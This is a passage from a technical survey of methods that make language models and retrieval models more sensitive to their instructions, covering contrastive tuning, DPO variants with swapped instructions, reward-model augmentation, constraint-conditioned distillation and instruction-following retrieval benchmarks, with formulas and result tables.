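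Pairs helped more with detailed requests. The InFoBench benchmark splits each request into separate requirements and measures the share that a response meets. Llama-3.1-8B met 36% without tuning, 69% after training on responses and 77% after training on pairs. Response tuning thus gave about four fifths of the improvement, and about nine tenths for Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. One request was for exam questions, each followed by keywords in brackets and separated by semicolons. The response-tuned model put the keywords first and separated them with commas, while the model trained on pairs got both details right.

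An and colleagues also mixed 500 refusals into 1,000 ordinary Alpaca responses to see whether the models could work out which requests to refuse. Gemma-2-9B refused 88% of unsafe requests after response tuning, close to the 92% it reached with pairs. The gap was much wider for Llama-3.1-8B (62% versus 91%) and Mistral-7B (49% versus 89%). Pretraining may help less here because many texts on the web simply answer such requests. If pretraining makes a response unlikely, a developer probably still needs examples that show which requests it belongs to.

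These results support the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a language model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that later tuning only brings them out. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) made the hypothesis measurable by defining a task's complexity, given a model, as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score with access to the model's weights. Nobody can compute this length exactly, so they built programs from compressed training data, small weight updates or prompts, and used the programs' lengths as upper bounds.

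The tests covered maths, translation and instruction following. Pretrained models could reach strong scores, but this could take a program megabytes or even gigabytes long. Post-training cut the required length by several orders of magnitude, and on some tasks a program of 151 kilobytes was enough for a strong score. Bringing out an ability can therefore take a lot of information, even if the model acquired it in pretraining.

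*On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) cautions that the response-only results need further validation. The response-tuned models in these two studies had at most 9 billion parameters.

### Contrastive Instruction Tuning

If pretraining already makes a model sensitive to instructions, further training might be more useful if it made the model respond consistently to different wordings of the same instruction. In *Contrastive Instruction Tuning*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried to do this with a contrastive loss on the model's internal representations.

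Each training example has an instruction ℓ, an input o and an answer a. The positive example replaces ℓ with a paraphrase ℓ⁺ and keeps o and a. Each negative example keeps ℓ and changes both o and a. For example, if the task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, the positive example has the same sentence with a reworded instruction, and a negative example has the same instruction with a sentence whose answer is the opposite.

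Let h be the model's internal state at the last token of the original example, h⁺ the state for the positive and hⱼ⁻ the state for negative j. The contrastive loss is

L_con = −log [exp(sim(h, h⁺)/τ) / (exp(sim(h, h⁺)/τ) + Σⱼ exp(sim(h, hⱼ⁻)/τ))]

where sim is cosine similarity and τ is 0.05. The full objective adds this to the usual loss for generating the answer, L_gen:

L = L_gen + w L_con, with w = min(λ, L_gen / L_con)

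The weight w keeps the two losses at a similar size, and training treats it as a constant. The published formula has max instead of min, but Yan and colleagues describe λ as an upper bound, which requires min. The best value of λ they tried was 1,000, and much larger values hurt performance.

Yan and colleagues first tried negatives from other tasks, with different instructions and different inputs. The contrastive loss fell quickly, but the model became only slightly more robust, because its representations of different tasks were already far apart. The formula shows why such negatives help so little. Suppose the positive has a similarity of 0.9 and there is one negative. If the negative's similarity is 0.8, the loss is log(1 + e⁻²), or about 0.13. If it is 0.3, the loss is log(1 + e⁻¹²), or about 0.000006, so the model has almost nothing left to learn from it. They therefore took their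 negatives from the same task.

The experiment started from Alpaca and trained it on 52,000 examples from 25 datasets in the FLAN collection, which has ten instruction templates for each dataset. Each example had a second version that used a different template. A control model was trained on the same data with only the usual loss, so any difference between the two models comes from the contrastive term.

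The test used ten datasets from GLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tasks. The models had trained on these tasks but had not seen the test instructions. Each dataset had six instructions of each type below, and the table gives average accuracy.

| Test instructions | Alpaca | Control | With contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 52.0% | 69.2% | 71.1% |
| Characters changed | 46.3% | 65.6% | 69.4% |
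| Words replaced | 45.0% | 63.1% | 67.5% |
| Random characters added at the end | 50.4% | 65.8% | 68.8% |
| Paraphrased | 52.7% | 67.9% | 69.4% |

Most of the improvement over Alpaca came from the extra training data. The contrastive loss added another 1.5 to 4.4 points. It helped most when words had been replaced, cutting the accuracy drop relative to unaltered instructions from 6.1 points to 3.6. It helped least with paraphrases, even though it used paraphrases as positive examples. The gap between unaltered and paraphrased instructions grew slightly, from 1.3 points to 1.7, because accuracy on the unaltered ones rose more.

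Some of the gain may come from the model learning the tasks better. Accuracy rose by 6.3 points on judging grammar and 5.4 points on identifying paraphrases, but by less than 2 points on sentiment and on inference between sentences. Yan and colleagues suggest that the contrastive loss helps directly with grammar and paraphrase tasks by separating inputs with different meanings or answers. Performance also became more consistent across instructions. On paraphrase identification, the standard deviation fell from 11.0 to 5.9 points.

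### What the loss does not reward

The contrastive loss rewards paraphrase invariance but has no term for instruction sensitivity. The examples it compares have either the same instruction or a paraphrase of it, so the instruction never helps to tell a positive from a negative. An encoder that discarded the instruction and kept only the input and the answer could minimise the loss, because it would represent the original and the positive identically and could still separate the negatives.

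The generation loss could make a model sensitive to its instruction, but only if the data require it. A FLAN input usually belongs to one task, and its format often makes that task easy to recognise. The entropy of the instruction given the input, H(ℓ | o), is then low, as it is in a LIBERO suite with one task per scene.

To fix this, the negative would have to keep the input and the answer and change only the instruction, so that the answer becomes wrong. Zhao and colleagues' altered navigation instructions worked this way, and some preference-training methods for language models use similar pairs. Bringing back negatives from other tasks wouldn't help, because their inputs differ too. If the input stayed the same but both the instruction and the answer changed, the encoder could still tell the examples apart by the answer, which h includes.

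The reported tests can't show whether the model became less sensitive to its instructions, because all the altered instructions were supposed to mean the same as the originals. A model that relied less on its instructions could therefore score higher. *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025) studies another remedy with the same aim, training on noisy instructions, and describes one that uses learned prompt embeddings to align similar instructions.

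### When a small change should matter

Pulling the representations of paraphrases together could also make a model less sensitive to small changes that reverse an instruction, such as replacing "include" with "exclude". Yan and colleagues didn't test for this, so it is an inference from the loss. The effect would depend on whether the representations encode such reversals separately from ordinary differences in wording.

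A simple linear model shows how much this matters. Suppose that paraphrases differ along one direction in the representation, and that training shrinks differences along this direction to a fraction k of their original size. If a decisive change moves the representation at an angle with cosine c to that direction, the fraction of its effect that survives is

√(1 − c² + k²c²)

With k = 0.2, more than 99% of the effect remains when c = 0.1, but only 47% remains when c = 0.9. The risk is therefore greatest when the representation reflects surface wording more than meaning. Negatives that differ in the decisive word would counteract this shrinkage, but same-task negatives with identical instructions would not. Mislabelled positives are a more direct danger, because a supposed paraphrase that changes the task trains the model to ignore the change.

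In the closest available test, which comes from robotics, base OpenVLA still depended on its instructions after Li and colleagues trained it on paraphrased commands. The training also raised success on phrasings it did not include to 83.6%, compared with 56.4% for the control. On LIBERO's Goal suite, the drop in success caused by paraphrasing shrank from 36.8 points to 4.0, and success when the policy was given another task's instruction stayed at zero. The policy also remained sensitive to fairly specific differences in the Spatial suite, where tasks differ only in the phrase that identifies which bowl to pick up.

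Li and colleagues used data augmentation rather than a contrastive loss on representations. They also tried adding a loss that made the policy's predictions agree across wordings, but it gave no measurable benefit beyond that of the augmented data.

For language models, Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, provide a suitable test of sensitivity, though they didn't apply it to contrastive tuning. They keep the input fixed and change what the instruction asks for. A model must choose an incorrect option instead of the correct one, give the opposite of a text's sentiment, or return twice the answer to a maths problem. If a is the usual correct answer, ℓ the usual instruction and ℓ′ the changed one, their failure rate is

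P(the model answers a under ℓ′ | the model answers a under ℓ)

The condition restricts the test to questions the model can answer, so a low failure rate can't come simply from the model not knowing the usual answer.

They tested instruction-tuned Qwen3.5 models of five sizes. When told to choose a wrong option on a reading-comprehension test for middle-school students, the smallest model, with 0.8 billion parameters, still chose the correct one in 95.7% of these cases. The largest, with 27 billion, did so in 4.2%. On grade-school science questions, the rate fell from 79.8% to 0.5% between the smallest and largest models. On one set of arithmetic problems, however, the 27-billion model failed more often than the 9-billion one.

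The models had to answer without explaining their reasoning, and for multiple-choice questions the researchers took the option letter with the highest score. The middle-sized models were also sensitive to the wording of the changed instruction, so a test of contrastive tuning would need several wordings of each instruction and its reversal. If tuning improved accuracy across wordings but raised the failure rate on reversals, the model would have become more consistent partly by becoming less sensitive to the instruction's meaning.

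## Swapped instructions in preference training and reward models

After instruction tuning, developers often train a language model on preferences. Each example has an instruction ℓ, a preferred response a⁺ and a rejected response a⁻. In direct preference optimization (DPO), a widely used method, the score of a response depends on how much more probable it has become since training began:

s(ℓ, a) = β log [π_θ(a | ℓ) / π_ref(a | ℓ)]

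Here π_θ is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before training, and β sets the scale. The loss is

L_DPO = −log σ(s(ℓ, a⁺) − s(ℓ, a⁻))

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the difference into a probability that a⁺ is the better response.

Both responses in a preference pair come with the same instruction, so the model may be able to tell which one was preferred without reading it. If people usually prefer the longer response, for example, the model can lower its loss by making long responses more probable whatever the user asks. The information bound applies here too, with the preference label c in place of the output. Reading the instruction can lower the loss by at most H(c | a₁, a₂), the uncertainty about the winner given only the two responses. If the longer response wins 80% of the time, this bound is at most 0.72 bits. If the rejected response contains an obvious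 blunder, the bound is close to zero.

### Preference training without the image

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MDPO*, tested whether a model needs all its inputs to learn from preferences. They used DPO to train Bunny, a 3-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images, on 10,000 preferences, once with the images and once without. On a benchmark designed to catch invented details, the version trained without images did about as well as the other, or slightly better. They call this problem unconditional preference, because the model learns which response is better in general, not which is better for the image.

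Ordinary DPO had raised Bunny's score only from 2.11 to 2.28, which left little room for a difference to appear. The missing input was also part of the observation o, not the instruction. But the loss treats all inputs alike, and Wang and colleagues suggest that DPO may neglect other inputs in the same way.

Their remedy keeps the question and the preferred response but changes the image. They add the loss

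−log σ(s(o, ℓ, a⁺) − s(o⁻, ℓ, a⁺))

where o⁻ is a random crop of less than 20% of the original image o. A model that ignores the image gives both terms the same score and gains nothing. They also add a second loss that discourages the preferred response from becoming less probable during training, as often happens with DPO.

Bunny scored 2.96 with both additions, 2.50 with only the image loss, and 2.36 with only the second loss, so the additions worked much better together than alone. About half of the improvement over ordinary DPO came from questions with a false premise about the image, where the average score rose from 1.50 to 4.17.

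The image loss allows a different shortcut. A model could learn to recognise crops and lower the probability of all the usual kinds of answer whenever it sees one, without checking whether an answer fits the image. Comparing two images for one response can therefore reward general preferences among images, just as comparing two responses to one image can reward general preferences among responses.

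### Cancelling scores that ignore the instruction

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *IOPO*, vary both sides of the comparison at once. IOPO stands for input-output preference optimization. Suppose ℓ₁ asks for a hotel description in capitals, ℓ₂ asks for the same description in lower case, and a₁ and a₂ are good responses to each. The two matched pairs must together outscore the two mismatched ones:

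L_IOPO = −log σ(Δ)

Δ = s(ℓ₁, a₁) + s(ℓ₂, a₂) − s(ℓ₁, a₂) − s(ℓ₂, a₁)

We can split any score into a part f that depends only on the instruction, a part g that depends only on the response, and a remainder h that depends on how they go together:

s(ℓ, a) = f(ℓ) + g(a) + h(ℓ, a)

In Δ, each instruction and each response appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. All the f and g terms therefore cancel:

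Δ = h(ℓ₁, a₁) + h(ℓ₂, a₂) − h(ℓ₁, a₂) − h(ℓ₂, a₁)

If a model's score has no h term, then Δ is zero and the loss is log 2, the same as for random guessing. Learning that polite or detailed responses are better in general doesn't lower this loss.

The f terms have to cancel too, because probabilities must add up to one. Suppose training multiplies the probability of each response a by exp(g(a)/β), whatever the instruction ℓ. The results must then be divided by a constant N(ℓ), which differs between instructions, to make them add up to one. The score becomes g(a) − β log N(ℓ), and both parts cancel.

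The published objective looks different. It is −log σ((Π₁ + Π₂)/2), with

Π₁ = 2s(ℓ₁, a₁) − s(ℓ₁, a₂) − s(ℓ₂, a₁)

Π₂ = 2s(ℓ₂, a₂) − s(ℓ₂, a₁) − s(ℓ₁, a₂)

Half the sum of these is exactly Δ, so the cancellation holds. Zhang and colleagues describe the objective as combining a preference between outputs with a preference between inputs. But over the full set of four pairs, these are the same quantity:

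[s(ℓ₁, a₁) − s(ℓ₁, a₂)] + [s(ℓ₂, a₂) − s(ℓ₂, a₁)] = Δ = [s(ℓ₁, a₁) − s(ℓ₂, a₁)] + [s(ℓ₂, a₂) − s(ℓ₁, a₂)]

Because Δ is a sum, a large margin under one instruction can offset a mistake under the other. Suppose a₁ correctly outscores a₂ by 5 under ℓ₁ but wrongly outscores it by 1 under ℓ₂. Then Δ is 4 and the loss is only 0.02. IOPO neither rewards nor corrects a general preference for a₁.

Ordinary DPO does correct it if the training data include both comparisons, a₁ over a₂ under ℓ₁ and a₂ over a₁ under ℓ₂. If a model prefers a₁ by d whatever the instruction, its average loss is

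½ [log(1 + e⁻ᵈ) + log(1 + eᵈ)]

This loss is lowest at d = 0, where it is log 2, or about 0.69, and it rises to 1.13 at d = 2. Swapped data are therefore enough to penalize a model for ignoring the instruction, without a new loss function.

### What the swapped pairs improved

Zhang and colleagues built their pairs from about 119,000 instructions, which averaged more than four constraints each, such as a required format, tone or length. A large language model edited the constraints so that the original response would no longer comply, then wrote a response to the edited instruction. The researchers kept only the responses that the same model gave full marks. For the ordinary DPO data, the model instead wrote a deliberately worse response to the original instruction. A model in training may be able to recognise some of these worse responses without reading the instruction.

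They also tested versions that use only one kind of comparison. Going by their formula, the version that compares responses under each instruction is ordinary DPO on the swapped data. The table gives the average of eight scores from four benchmarks and, separately, the strict score on IFEval, a benchmark where a program can check whether responses follow the instructions.

| Training | Qwen2-7B, average | Llama-3.1-8B, average | Qwen2-7B, IFEval | Llama-3.1-8B, IFEval |
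|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, ordinary pairs | 63.9 | 69.5 | 52.7 | 71.5 |
| Swapped data, comparing responses | 65.2 | 70.6 | 56.7 | 77.9 |
| Swapped data, comparing instructions | 64.6 | 70.7 | 55.1 | 77.3 |
| Full IOPO | 66.7 | 72.0 | 59.9 | 78.2 |

A little under half of IOPO's average gain over ordinary DPO came from the swapped data, and the rest came from the joint loss. For Llama on IFEval, nearly all of the gain came from the data. Llama scored 74.3 on IFEval before preference training and lower after ordinary DPO, so part of IOPO's gain there comes from avoiding that drop. IOPO also needs about twice as much memory as DPO.

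A version of IOPO that needs less compute uses only Π₁. General preferences no longer cancel, because a score g that depends only on the response gives Π₁ = g(a₁) − g(a₂). Yet this version scored on average only 0.48 points below full IOPO, and 2.03 above DPO. Exact cancellation therefore seems to matter little with these data, probably because the same model wrote both responses and both received full marks, so there were few general differences to exploit.

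All these benchmarks measure how often a model satisfies its instruction. None of the reported tests changes one constraint, keeps the rest of the request fixed, and measures whether the response changes.

### Responses to other prompts

A reward model scores responses, and developers use the scores to train another model. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes two possible causes of a preference label. One is how well each response answers the prompt. The other is features that depend only on the responses, such as length, bold type or a stock opening phrase, which the paper calls artifacts. In ordinary data, both responses address the prompt, and the better one may also be longer. If quality and artifacts always go together, no amount of such data can show whether the artifacts affect the label.

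To separate the two causes, they add responses from other prompts. For each prompt, they randomly choose two others and take the preferred and rejected response from each. Each of the prompt's own two responses counts as better than any of these four, which gives eight new comparisons. Any two of the four count as a tie, which gives six more. A long response that wins under its own prompt now loses under others, so its length doesn't help predict the result in these comparisons.

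They expected most of the new comparisons to be too easy, so they first trained an ordinary reward model and tested it on a random half of the new comparisons. They kept only those where the model's predicted probability was wrong by at least 0.2. Adding these increased the training set from 700,000 comparisons to 2.4 million.

*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) later repeated the method with a tenth of the original data. Both groups used a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and measured accuracy on RewardBench, a set of response pairs in which the better response is known.

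| Reward model | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original study, ordinary | 97.8% | 51.5% | 78.5% | 94.6% | 80.6% |
| Original study, with swaps | 96.5% | 65.6% | 83.9% | 90.6% | 84.2% |
| Repeat, ordinary | 96.4% | 63.4% | 89.7% | 82.9% | 83.1% |
| Repeat, with swaps | 97.2% | 68.0% | 81.0% | 91.4% | 84.4% |

Swaps helped with hard chat questions in both experiments, but their effects on safety and reasoning were reversed between the two. The repeat wasn't exact, because Lu and colleagues used a kind of reward model that has no natural way to represent ties. Swaps may also mislabel some safety examples. A refusal written for one harmful request can be a good response to another, but the method would mark it as the worse response.

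Liu and colleagues also used their reward models to choose training pairs for DPO. The resulting model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 rose from 33.5% to 52.5%, while its unadjusted win rate rose from 41.1% to 43.3%. Its average response was 29% shorter. A competing reward model designed to remove only length bias reached 48.3% on the length-adjusted measure, so correcting that bias may account for much of the benefit.

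Random swaps may not teach a reward model much more than topic matching. A model could prefer on-topic responses to off-topic ones and choose the longer response when both are on topic. If it also treated all off-topic responses as equal, it would get every new comparison right while still favoring the longer response in the original pairs.

Length bias did shrink, possibly because the filter kept comparisons that the ordinary reward model had got wrong. These presumably included many where an off-topic response was longer or better formatted. About 60% of preferred responses in the original data were the longer of the two, but in the final data preferred responses were shorter on average than rejected ones. The reward model may therefore have learned to stop favouring longer responses without learning to rely more on the prompt. The ties, which penalise the model for preferring one off-topic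 response to another, made little difference to the results.

Lu and colleagues provide evidence that topic matching wouldn't be enough. They trained a decoder to reconstruct a representation of the prompt from a response, and used the error to measure how well the two matched. Original responses scored higher on this measure than longer or more flattering rewrites 87.7% of the time, but preferred responses scored higher than rejected ones only 48.7% of the time, which is no better than chance. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) tried to fool an ordinary reward model with responses to other prompts. They never succeeded on 128 test prompts, although they consider the augmentation useful.

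Harder negatives also worked better in the image experiments. With ordinary DPO, 44.3% of Bunny's descriptions mentioned objects that weren't in the picture. Wang and colleagues reduced this only to 40.7% by using random images as negatives, but to 27.0% by using crops of the original image.

### Edited constraints that some responses still satisfy

Small edits to an instruction make harder negatives than random swaps, but they can produce wrong labels. In IOPO, the editing model was told to add, delete or revise constraints, each a third of the time. A response that satisfies five constraints also satisfies any four of them. So if ℓ₂ only deletes a constraint, a₁ is still a correct response to ℓ₂, and if ℓ₂ only adds one, a₂ is still correct for ℓ₁. In both cases, the loss treats a correct pair as mismatched. A final check by the language model may have removed some of these cases.

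Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following*, avoid this by classifying edits according to which responses remain acceptable. They change one constraint and keep the rest of the instruction fixed. There are three kinds of edit:

- Containment: every response that satisfies one instruction also satisfies the other, as with "at least 100 words" and "at least 50 words".
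- Partial overlap: some responses satisfy both, as with "at least 50 words" and "at most 100 words".
- Disjoint: no response satisfies both, as with "all capitals" and "all lower case".

A language model writes a small program to check each constraint, and the researchers use these programs to sort responses. When the original and edited instructions partly overlap, a response that satisfies only one of them loses under the other. A response that satisfies both can win under either instruction but never loses.

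This fixes the labels but brings back a shortcut. A response that satisfies only one instruction wins once and loses once, so a model gains nothing by favouring it under both. But responses that satisfy both instructions always win, so a model could learn to favour them regardless of which instruction it receives.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with DPO on 12,000 such pairs, built from IFEval instructions. The share of held-out IFEval instructions that the model followed completely rose from 71.2% to 90.7%, while the best of three other ways of building preference data reached 75.7%. On IFBench, which has different kinds of constraints, the share rose from 26.5% to 32.0%, and the best alternative reached 31.3%. Most of the advantage was therefore specific to the kinds of constraints used in training.

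Li and colleagues also changed one constraint at a time in the test instructions. Training raised the model's success on these edited instructions from 50–59% to 63–69%, depending on the kind of edit. Success on the original instructions, which resembled the training data, rose more, so the gap between the two widened from 12–21 points to 22–28.

A much larger model, DeepSeek v3.1, wrote the responses for this experiment. When Qwen generated its own responses in a related form of training, it reached only 76.9% on IFEval. Leaving out any one kind of edit lowered the 90.7% result to between 82.9% and 85.9%, and leaving out disjoint edits lowered it most. The researchers didn't compare their method with IOPO.

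### Removing one constraint at a time

Preference methods give a whole response one label, even if only a few words in it violate the instruction. *Counterfactual Constraint-Conditioned On-Policy Distillation for Multi-Constraint Instruction Following* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) assigns credit to individual tokens (words or parts of words). It uses distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's probabilities. The student writes a response to the full instruction, and the teacher scores that same response with the full instruction and again with each constraint removed in turn.

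For constraint i and token aₜ, the change in the teacher's log-probability is

δᵢ(t) = log P_T(aₜ | ℓ, a₍<t₎) − log P_T(aₜ | ℓ without constraint i, a₍<t₎)

where a₍<t₎ is the response so far. This is the log-ratio from the discussion of the information bound, applied to one constraint and one token. Suppose the instruction requires lower case, and the teacher gives "paris" a probability of 60% with this constraint and 5% without it. Then δ is log 12, or about 2.5. A word that the teacher would have expected anyway gets a value close to zero.

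The student's reward for each token is

rₜ = log P_T(aₜ | ℓ, a₍<t₎) − log π_θ(aₜ | ℓ, a₍<t₎) + 2 clip(Σᵢ δᵢ(t))

where the clip keeps the sum between −5 and 5. The first two terms are ordinary distillation. The last term rewards dependence on the constraints, which isn't the same as compliance. The link between the two comes from the teacher, which the researchers had already trained to satisfy constraints.

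They tested two students on seven benchmarks. The table gives the average percentage of responses that met every constraint.

| Model | Student with 1.5 billion parameters | Student with 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | 32.3% | 59.4% |
| Ordinary distillation | 47.6% | 61.9% |
| Ordinary distillation, with shortened instructions added to the training data | 47.8% | 62.3% |
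| Distillation with the constraint reward | 51.4% | 64.3% |
| Teacher | 57.8% | 62.8% |

Adding training instructions that each lacked one constraint hardly helped. The improvement came from comparing the teacher's predictions with and without each constraint. The larger student was the same size as its teacher and outperformed it.

Removing all the constraints at once achieves most of this improvement. The smaller student scored 50.5% with this method, compared with 51.4% when the constraints were removed one at a time. Removing them one at a time also misses the effect of redundant constraints. If two constraints require the same thing, removing either one changes nothing, so both get a δ near zero even though together they determine the output. Removing both at once would show their effect.

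The method gave smaller gains when Zheng and colleagues replaced the better teacher with a frozen copy of each student, with the averages rising to 37.7% and 61.9%. This is consistent with Hewitt and colleagues' finding that models already contain a good deal of information about how responses relate to instructions before training elicits it.

### Correcting the first mistake in a reasoning trace

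In *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits*, Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) keep the task and the instruction fixed and change a few tokens of the model's own reasoning. The instructions cover how the model writes its reasoning before the final answer, for example in capital letters only, without commas or in a particular language.

The model first writes a reasoning trace. An editor (a program or GPT-5) finds the first violation and replaces as little text as possible. The model then continues from the corrected text, and the editor looks for the next violation. Corrections average fewer than two tokens. Training increases the probability of the corrected tokens and discourages the model from changing its behaviour elsewhere.

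The researchers trained Qwen3-32B in several ways and tested it on ReasonIF, a benchmark of instructions like those used in training. They also tested it on three new kinds of instruction and on olympiad maths problems with no instruction about reasoning.

| Training | ReasonIF | New kinds of instruction | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 2% | 61% |
| Imitating whole corrected traces | 40% | 5% | 61% |
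| Imitating whole GPT-5 responses | 92% | 63% | 43% |
| Reinforcement learning with a compliance reward | 64% | 30% | 60% |
| Corrections only, collected once | 87% | 68% | 57% |
| Corrections only, updated during training | 97% | 34% | 59% |

The second and fifth rows use the same corrected traces. They differ mainly in whether the model learns to predict every token or only the corrections, and training on only the corrections more than doubled compliance. A likely reason is that the model can soon infer the instruction from a partial trace, as it can from any partial response. Corrections come where the model would otherwise have gone wrong, so the preceding text is evidently not enough there and the instruction provides more information. Removing the penalty on other changes made the results less consistent, but training on corrections alone still beat imitating whole traces.

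Updating the corrections during training gave the best results on familiar instructions but halved success on new ones. Yakovleva and colleagues suggest that the later corrections focused on the mistakes that remained in the six kinds of instruction used in training, while the fixed set kept the original variety of mistakes.

They also used the method to teach the model to draft an answer, check it against the user's constraint and revise it if necessary. On IFEval prompts with a single constraint of a kind seen in training, accuracy rose from 85% to 96%. On kinds not seen in training, it fell from 93% to 91%, which could be due to chance. The model found and revised only 18% of the 631 first drafts that broke a constraint, though 62% of those revisions succeeded.

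## Instruction negatives in text retrieval

Search offers a clean test of whether a model uses its instruction. A retrieval model receives a query, such as "battery storage systems", and ranks documents by how well they match. An instruction can narrow the request, for example to documents written for teenagers. The query and the documents make up the observation o, and the ranking is the output a. Researchers can hold o fixed, change only the instruction ℓ, and check whether a different document comes first. The model only has to order existing documents, whereas a robot might choose the right object and then drop it.

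Many retrieval models are language models retrained as encoders. The encoder turns the query and instruction into one vector and each document into its own vector, and a document's score is the cosine similarity between its vector and the query's. The encoder processes documents without the instruction, so the instruction can change the ranking only by changing the query's vector. Rerankers are slower models that process the instruction, query and document together.

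### How far the ranking moves

Weller, Chang and colleagues (2024) built the *FOLLOWIR* benchmark from news collections in which professional assessors had judged the relevance of documents using detailed written instructions. Two experts narrowed the instructions for 104 queries so that roughly half of the relevant documents no longer qualified.

A document that has just become irrelevant should fall in the ranking. If its rank is R under the original instruction and R′ under the narrowed one, its score is

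1 − R/R′ if it falls or stays in place

R′/R − 1 if it rises

The benchmark's measure, p-MRR, averages these scores within each query and then across queries. The usual scale runs from −100 to 100, and a model that ignores the change gets 0. Suppose a narrowed instruction rules out two documents. One falls from 2nd place to 8th and scores 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. The other rises from 4th place to 3rd and scores 3/4 − 1 = −0.25. The average is 0.25, or 25 on the usual scale.

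Most retrieval models had a p-MRR close to or below zero, including some that ranked documents well. OpenAI's large embedding model had one of the best scores for ordinary ranking quality, but its p-MRR was −2.7. Models with poor p-MRR did better when given only keywords from the instruction, which suggests that they were using the instruction as a list of extra search terms. *Can Instructed Retrieval Models Really Support Exploration?* (2026) shows that ordinary ranking quality is a poor guide to whether a model follows instructions. Replacing specific instructions with a generic one left GritLM-7B's ranking quality about the same, while its p-MRR fell almost to zero.

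p-MRR has its own weaknesses. It depends only on the ratio of the two ranks, so a fall from 1st to 2nd counts as much as a fall from 50th to 100th. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Content Relevance*, tested it on InfoSearch, their benchmark of instructions about features such as a document's length or keywords. Instructor-XL scored 30.4 and GPT-4o 15.0, even though adding the instruction moved the requested document from an average rank of 2.6 to 1.7 with GPT-4o and left it at 30.5 with Instructor-XL. Random changes in ranking can also raise p-MRR, because a document near the top has more room to fall than to rise.

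### Passages that satisfy only the query

In *Promptriever*, Weller, Van Durme and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter retriever to respond to instructions. They started from MS MARCO, about 491,000 web queries with relevant passages. For each query, Llama 3 wrote an instruction that added requirements the relevant passage already met. For example, the instruction for a query about which type of volcanic eruption nobody had seen added the requirement that the passage explain how that type of volcano forms.

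The right passage is the same with or without such an instruction, so a model could still ignore it. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o write four more passages for each query and instruction. One satisfied both, and three were instruction negatives, which satisfied the query but not the instruction. For example, an instruction negative might name the type of eruption without explaining how the volcano forms.

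Only about two in three of the attempted negatives were correct, so the researchers filtered them with FollowIR-7B, a reranker from the earlier benchmark project. It agreed with human judges 84% of the time, while the judges agreed with each other 75% of the time. Using FollowIR-7B, the researchers also found that about 15% of the instructions ruled out the original passage, which they then replaced with a GPT-4o passage that satisfied both the query and the instruction.

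To separate the effect of the negatives from that of the instructions, they trained several versions:

| Training | p-MRR on FollowIR | Ordinary ranking score |
|---|---|---|
| Queries without instructions | −3.1 | 23.0 |
| Generic instructions | −3.0 | 24.4 |
| Specific instructions, shuffled between queries | −0.9 | 24.6 |
| Specific instructions, correctly matched | 5.7 | 25.6 |
| The same, with instruction negatives | 8.8 | 26.2 |
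| The same, with twice as much data | 11.2 | 26.1 |

Correctly matched instructions account for most of the improvement. The model trained without instruction negatives scored 5.7, which doesn't fit Weller and colleagues' statement that such models ignore their instructions. Llama 3 could see the right passage when it wrote each instruction, so the instruction probably helped the retrieval model distinguish that passage from similar ones. Instruction negatives added another 3.1 points. They didn't improve results on a second benchmark, InstructIR, where the ranking score went from 91.9 to 91.5.

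GPT-4o wrote all the negatives, while most of the correct passages came from the web. A model could lower its loss by ranking GPT-4o's prose below other writing, whatever the instruction. This shortcut wouldn't help on FollowIR's news articles, so it can't explain the gain there, but it could have made the negatives less effective.

Zhuang, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Instruction Following Retrieval Models*, made negatives by changing the instruction or the query and pairing each altered version with its own passage. Their dataset, InF-IR, has 38,759 correct examples and two negatives for each. They compared several losses on seven models. A loss that only compared instructions for a given passage left all seven with a negative p-MRR. Such a loss never trains the model to choose between passages, as search requires. A loss that compared both passages and instructions did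 better than one that compared only passages for four models, worse for two and the same for one.

### Making each negative right under another instruction

An instruction negative fails one user's instruction but may be what another user wants. In *Dual-View Training for Instruction-Following Information Retrieval*, Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2026) used this to get a second training example from each Promptriever example. Given an instruction ℓ, its right passage a⁺ and an instruction negative a⁻, a large language model wrote a complementary instruction, ℓ′, that made a⁻ right and a⁺ wrong. In the volcano example, ℓ′ might require a passage that names the eruption type without background on how the volcano forms.

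The model that wrote ℓ′ had to include at least one objective constraint that ruled out a⁺, such as a region, period, audience or format. The query's other instruction negatives also had to remain wrong under ℓ′. One person checked 100 of the new instructions and judged over 99% usable.

Each passage in the pair is now right once and wrong once, so a model that always prefers the same passage, whether for GPT-4o's style or any other fixed reason, can't be right both times. IOPO's matched and mismatched pairs work similarly, as do CAST's several instructions for one camera image.

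Wu and Zhang (2026), in *When Direction Matters*, derive the exact condition for getting both answers right. Let s be the model's score for a passage under an instruction, with the query fixed. Let b be the average lead of a⁺ over a⁻ under the two instructions, and r half the amount by which the lead changes between them. Then

s(ℓ, a⁺) − s(ℓ, a⁻) = r + b

s(ℓ′, a⁻) − s(ℓ′, a⁺) = r − b

Both differences are positive only if r > |b|, so the instruction's effect must be larger than the model's general preference for one passage. If a⁺ leads by 0.10 under ℓ and still leads by 0.04 under ℓ′, then b is 0.07 and r is 0.03. Changing the instruction moves the scores in the right direction, but not far enough to reverse the ranking.

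Zeng and colleagues trained a 305-million-parameter encoder on four datasets. In the table, the original examples come from Promptriever and include instructions, and the ordinary examples are the same queries without the instructions.

| Training examples | p-MRR on FollowIR | Ordinary ranking score | p-MRR on InfoSearch, length | p-MRR on InfoSearch, keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
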